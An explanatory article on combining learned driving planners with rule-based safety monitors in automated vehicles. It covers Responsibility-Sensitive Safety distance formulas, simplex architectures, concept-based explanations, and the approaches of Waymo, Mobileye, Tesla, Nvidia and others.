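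An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. The Forum describes tests of eight pedestrian detectors in which the proportion of children who went undetected was 20 per cent higher than the proportion of adults. A fleet could reduce deaths overall while killing more children. The Forum relies here on the work of the safety researchers Philip Koopman and William Widen, who therefore want regulators to consider how risk is distributed as well as its total. This is a strong objection to using a single average, but regulators can address it without requiring determinism by setting more detailed outcome standards, such as separate limits for pedestrians and children.

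If manufacturers know the test scenarios in advance, they can tune a policy to pass those and neglect the rest. The Forum therefore recommends that authorities keep changing the scenarios and choose them at random. Tuning to known scenarios is especially easy with a deterministic policy, because one successful run in a repeatable simulator shows the developer that the car will pass that exact scenario.

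The licence comparison is weakest after a crash. A human driver who misjudges lorries is dangerous in one car, while a fault in a shared policy is present in every car running that version. The regulator has to decide quickly whether to stop the whole fleet, and it can't tell from a low average crash rate what went wrong or whether the repair will work. Aviation became safer partly because investigators looked for the cause of each failure and shared what they found. The Forum wants the same for automated vehicles. Investigators would need access to the evidence behind individual decisions, even if the manufacturer's fleet had met every safety target.

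## How do developers combine fixed rules with learned driving?

Developers can combine a learned planner with a separate, rule-based component called a run-time monitor. The planner proposes what the car should do, and the monitor approves the proposal or replaces it. If the monitor's rules are short and fixed, engineers can read and verify them even when nobody can interpret the planner.

### One merge, two decisions

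Suppose traffic is moving at 10 metres per second, and a merging car, which is 5 metres long, reaches a 30-metre gap in front of a lorry. The learned planner proposes merging. The monitor independently calculates how much room the vehicles need. The car needs 12.4 metres behind the vehicle in front, and the lorry needs 15.7 metres behind the car. Adding the car's length gives a total of about 33 metres. The gap is about 3 metres too short, so the monitor rejects the merge and the car waits. If the vehicle behind were an ordinary car, which can brake harder than a lorry, the total would be just under 30 metres and the monitor would approve the merge.

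A passenger who asks why the self-driving car didn't merge can now be told that the lorry would not have had room to stop. This explanation holds even if the planner is stochastic. If the planner proposes merging in front of the lorry 70 times in 100, the monitor blocks all 70 merges, so the car always waits. In front of the ordinary car, the monitor allows both merging and waiting, so the self-driving car still merges about 70 times in 100, and a wait is as hard to explain as before.

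### A formula for following distance

The distances in this example come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Their target was one fatality per billion hours of driving, which would take about 30 billion miles to prove that way.

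RSS turns a few common-sense rules into mathematics, beginning with the rule that a driver should not hit the car ahead. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The other four quantities are assumptions:

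- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the front car might brake.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

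d = 15 + 0.4 + 99.2 − 56.3 = 58.3 metres,

or nearly two seconds of driving. The merging example uses the same assumptions, except that b is 4 for the lorry.

### The required response and the blame

When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". The car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe.

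Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents the car from hitting the one ahead. The car starts at a safe distance, and no collision can happen while the distance stays safe. When the distance first becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room for the response, which ends with the car either at a safe distance or stopped. The same argument applies to the next unsafe moment. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B.

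Two vehicles collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car starts to merge only 10 metres in front of a lorry, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe, so the car has to stop moving sideways. If the car merges at a safe distance and then slows down, the lorry has to brake.

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they failed to make the proper response. When two road users who can see each other collide, at least one must have failed to do so, and if everyone complied there would be no collisions. A car with priority can still be responsible. For example, a car with a green light must brake for one stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible, as when a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle and the car behind has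 no time to stop.

These claims are about a model, not the law. Suppose a driver brakes at 9 metres per second squared to avoid a child, and the car behind, whose following distance was based on a maximum of 8, hits her car. She could be responsible under RSS, but a court might well disagree.

### Who chooses the numbers?

The result depends heavily on the four assumptions. The table shows how it changes in the example at 30 metres per second when only one assumption varies at a time.

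| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 58 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 70 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 115 m |
| The rear car will brake at 8 m/s² or more | 21 m |
| The rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² | 455 m |

The merge is equally sensitive to the chosen values. If the driver behind takes one second to react instead of half a second, their car needs 22 metres instead of 12.4, and the monitor blocks this merge too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, because no car can predict exactly how hard the one ahead will brake.

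In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast calculated that the safe distance at 25 metres per second ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be useless on a dry summer road. The researchers propose dividing the operational design domain into small sets of conditions, such as flat dry pavement, and proving safety separately for each. Each proof depends on the car correctly recognising its current conditions. Intel, which employed Weast and owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work.

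Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula doesn't cover, because its proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Suppose the front car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while the rear car travels at 30 and brakes at 8. Ignoring the response time, the front car needs 100 metres to stop and the rear car needs 56, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 8.3 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it crashes if it starts 5 metres behind. The researchers extended the formula to cover these cases.

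IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses assumptions like B without requiring developers to use RSS. According to *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote it, the standard lists the minimum foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a safety model must consider in certain scenarios. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, explains how to find suitable values. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

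Errors in perception matter because a monitor can't keep a safe distance from a vehicle the sensors have missed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) finds that a car with only a 0.01 per cent chance of overlooking a hazard still has a non-negligible chance of an accident in a year of continuous driving. A car that met ten such hazards a day would have about a 31 per cent chance of overlooking at least one in a year.

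### Proofs about a planner nobody has verified

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, study the "simplex" architecture, in which an advanced controller normally drives and a simpler baseline controller can make the proper response. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the RSS distance is about to become unsafe, and back when there is room to spare. They prove that the combination is safe regardless of how the advanced controller works. The advanced controller could even choose all its actions at random, because the baseline controller always takes over while it can still prevent a collision.

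Their proofs have the form "if P is true at the start and A stays true throughout, then G stays true throughout and Q is true at the end". In one example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. As long as the other cars keep a constant speed (A), the car avoids collisions (G) and reaches the place (Q). If another car changes speed, a second, more cautious layer takes over. This layer still guarantees no collisions, on weaker assumptions, but not that the car will reach the place.

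*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the RSS rules for following another car prevent collisions. Its method also turns the proven model into code in steps that preserve the proof, reducing the risk that a programming mistake will undermine it.

A car with a monitor verified in this way will avoid causing certain kinds of collision if its brakes work, its measurements are accurate and other drivers stay within the assumed limits. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the planner makes sensible progress, or what happens when the only way to avoid a crash is a maneuver the baseline controller can't perform.

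### What a veto costs

Mobileye designed RSS to avoid timid driving. *Vision Zero* (2019), its proposal to use RSS in cars with human drivers, predicts that most drivers would accept mild interventions but does not measure whether they do. Developers publish little about how often their monitors stop a car unnecessarily, so it is hard to estimate how much the monitors reduce comfort or delay trips.

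With the formula's 58-metre gaps and 5-metre cars, a lane moving at 30 metres per second carries about 1,700 cars an hour, whereas busy motorway lanes can carry over 2,000. The merging car may also have to wait for a larger gap than most human drivers would need.

False alarms can be a problem even when they are rare. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly detects danger, the car will brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours. Requiring two alarms in a row would nearly eliminate these events if the errors were independent, but it would delay the response to a real danger by a tenth of a second, or about 3 metres at motorway speed.

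### Many candidates, one choice

If a planner offers only one path and the monitor rejects it, the car has to use its fallback, usually braking. Many planners therefore generate dozens of candidate paths, score each one and choose the best. Suppose the merging car has three candidates. Merging ahead of the lorry scores 8 points for progress and comfort, merging behind it scores 6, and staying on the ramp scores 3. RSS rules out the first, so the car merges behind the lorry. The log can show the scores and the reason for the exclusion.

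If the planner generates its candidates at random, as a diffusion model does, the car may behave differently in identical situations. A fixed scoring rule always makes the same choice from the same list, but the list can differ each time. If each random draw has a 5 per cent chance of producing the path behind the lorry, a list of 16 candidates will include it 56 per cent of the time, and a list of 64 will include it 96 per cent of the time. A larger list therefore makes the car's behaviour more consistent, but requires more computing.

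Engineers can explain why the car chose one candidate path over the others, but if a better path was missing, they can't explain why the generator didn't produce it.

A rule-based score can also be too sensitive. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) describes a test that began with a recorded collision and moved the car's path sideways in small steps. One rule-based danger score fell from its maximum to zero between two paths only 2 centimetres apart. A score that combined rules with learning never changed by more than 0.019 from one step to the next. But it varied by only 0.19 between a collision and 6 metres of clearance, so a planner that traded it off against comfort would have to weight it heavily.

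### A planner that names its reasons

The score itself may be learned, which makes it harder to explain. Motional, a robotaxi company, and MIT addressed this with a system called CW-Net. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the system, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. The researchers started with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It scores each candidate path by how human-like it is, then picks the highest-scoring one.

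CW-Net replaces the planner's last layer with two others and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The first assigns probabilities to named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second calculates the score from those concepts alone.

In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1 per cent on every measure. Concept detection was much less reliable, averaging 54 per cent accuracy. CW-Net detected 77 per cent of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct.

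Kenny and colleagues then tested it in a real car on a closed course, with a safety driver:

- **Parked vehicles.** The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver blamed the area, but CW-Net showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again.
- **A traffic cone.** The car stopped beside a cone, and CW-Net showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped at the same place.
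- **A cyclist.** The car stopped safely every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The planner had in fact chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based backup had overruled it.

They also described these events to 120 people online. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's initial mistaken beliefs than those who saw a generic explanation, with average agreement ratings of 3.37 and 5.46. This is good evidence that the explanations correct misunderstandings, though not that they prevent crashes.

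In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the Motional researchers, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts only on the concepts. The planner does act on the number computed for each concept, but it is less clear that each number measures the concept it is named after. If most detections of "close to cyclist" occur with no cyclist nearby, the number must also depend on something else, and the explanation may mislead the passenger. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully account for such false detections. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it detected a concept.

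An accurate explanation of the planner can still fail to explain what the car did. In the cyclist test, the backup stopped the car when the planner didn't, so a log would have to record the backup's action as well as the planner's.

### Where the companies stand

Waymo uses a separate check that doesn't rely on fixed rules. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) argues that it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system makes decisions, and says that an independent onboard layer monitors every path its driving software proposes. This layer is "AI-based", so the proofs for simple monitors don't apply to it. Its value depends on how rarely it fails on the same paths as the planner. If the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the check misses one such path in 1,000, one gets through every 10 million hours. If shared blind spots cause the check to miss half of these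 paths, one gets through about every 20,000 hours.

Waymo also uses a single foundation model as the basis for its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driver, according to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). Testing could therefore miss blind spots that these components share. Waymo cites its crash record, the release criteria it published with *Safe to deploy* (2025), and 200 million autonomous miles as evidence of safety. Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car can't simply reload a bad answer.

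Mobileye's 2017 design relies more on fixed rules. RSS limits the commands, while learning helps to estimate which manoeuvre will work out best. Developers can therefore identify which safe distance the system was keeping, but not necessarily why it chose one safe manoeuvre over another. Mobileye supports the safety of planning with a proof and the safety of perception with tests. It argues that using separate sensing systems makes those tests manageable. If two systems each failed independently about once in 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. However, fog or glare could affect both at once, so their failures may not be independent.

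Wayve, a British developer, trains one foundation model to handle all of the driving. The company argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities and conditions, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. This argument concerns where the cars can drive, not how safely they drive. Wayve's researchers have also worked on models that answer questions about driving scenes in plain language, but Kenny and colleagues object that after-the-fact explanations may not reflect how the car decided what to do.

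Tesla replaced its hand-written modules with an end-to-end network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference in October 2025 that the old approach had been easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". One of his examples was a large puddle, which a car could drive through or avoid by briefly using the oncoming lane. The network can output intermediate results, such as a map of the occupied space around the car. These help engineers see what it detected but don't show why it acted. The test results Tesla supplied for its European application concern a system with an attentive driver, so they are weak evidence about driving without one.

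Nvidia's Alpamayo model generates a reason in words along with each planned path. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that this improved planning accuracy by up to 12 per cent in difficult cases, compared with a version that produced only paths. They also had to train the model to make its actions match its stated reasons, so a plausible reason is not necessarily the real one. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) notes that in most such systems, the reasoning is mainly an added explanation, not a separate step that controls the car. *GridDriver* (2026), which covers another planner that produces paths and explanations together, lists consistent reasoning among the planner's remaining problems. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a conventional driving system that runs alongside Alpamayo and takes over when a safety evaluator has too little confidence in the model, much like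 the simplex architecture.

Motional argues that purely end-to-end systems can get 80 to 90 per cent, perhaps 95, of the way to a driverless car, but don't give engineers enough insight to deal with the remaining cases. It doesn't explain how it measured those percentages, and it sells a competing approach.

### Traffic law as software

Some companies want to write traffic rules in a form that a computer can check. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, describes a system from Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung owns, and Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA. The system converts traffic legislation into rules and continuously checks the car's behaviour against them. The companies say this gives regulators "deterministic evidence" of why a vehicle made each decision. Both have a commercial interest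 in the claim, since Oxford Semantic Technologies makes the reasoning engine and Ignite develops software for cars.

Engineers can update explicit rules for another country without retraining the planner, and a regulator can read the rules and dispute a particular line. When the checker blocks an action, the rule it applied is the reason. But when it allows both merging and waiting, the rules show only that the planner's choice was legal, not why the planner made it.

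The law also leaves much to judgement. Before software can apply a rule that a merging driver must not force others to brake sharply, someone has to define "sharply" as a number, which raises the same problem as choosing B in RSS. Rules can also conflict with good driving. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped lorry, but a strict checker would have kept them behind it unless someone had written an exception.

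End-to-end developers argue that nobody can write enough exceptions to fixed rules. A learned planner may handle a puddle or a flock of geese that no programmer thought of, because it was trained on examples of people dealing with something similar. But it may also stop for a vehicle that isn't there, as Motional's planner did beside the cone. A monitor limited to preventing collisions avoids much of this dispute because it needs no rule for puddles and only has to check whether the oncoming lane is clear for long enough.
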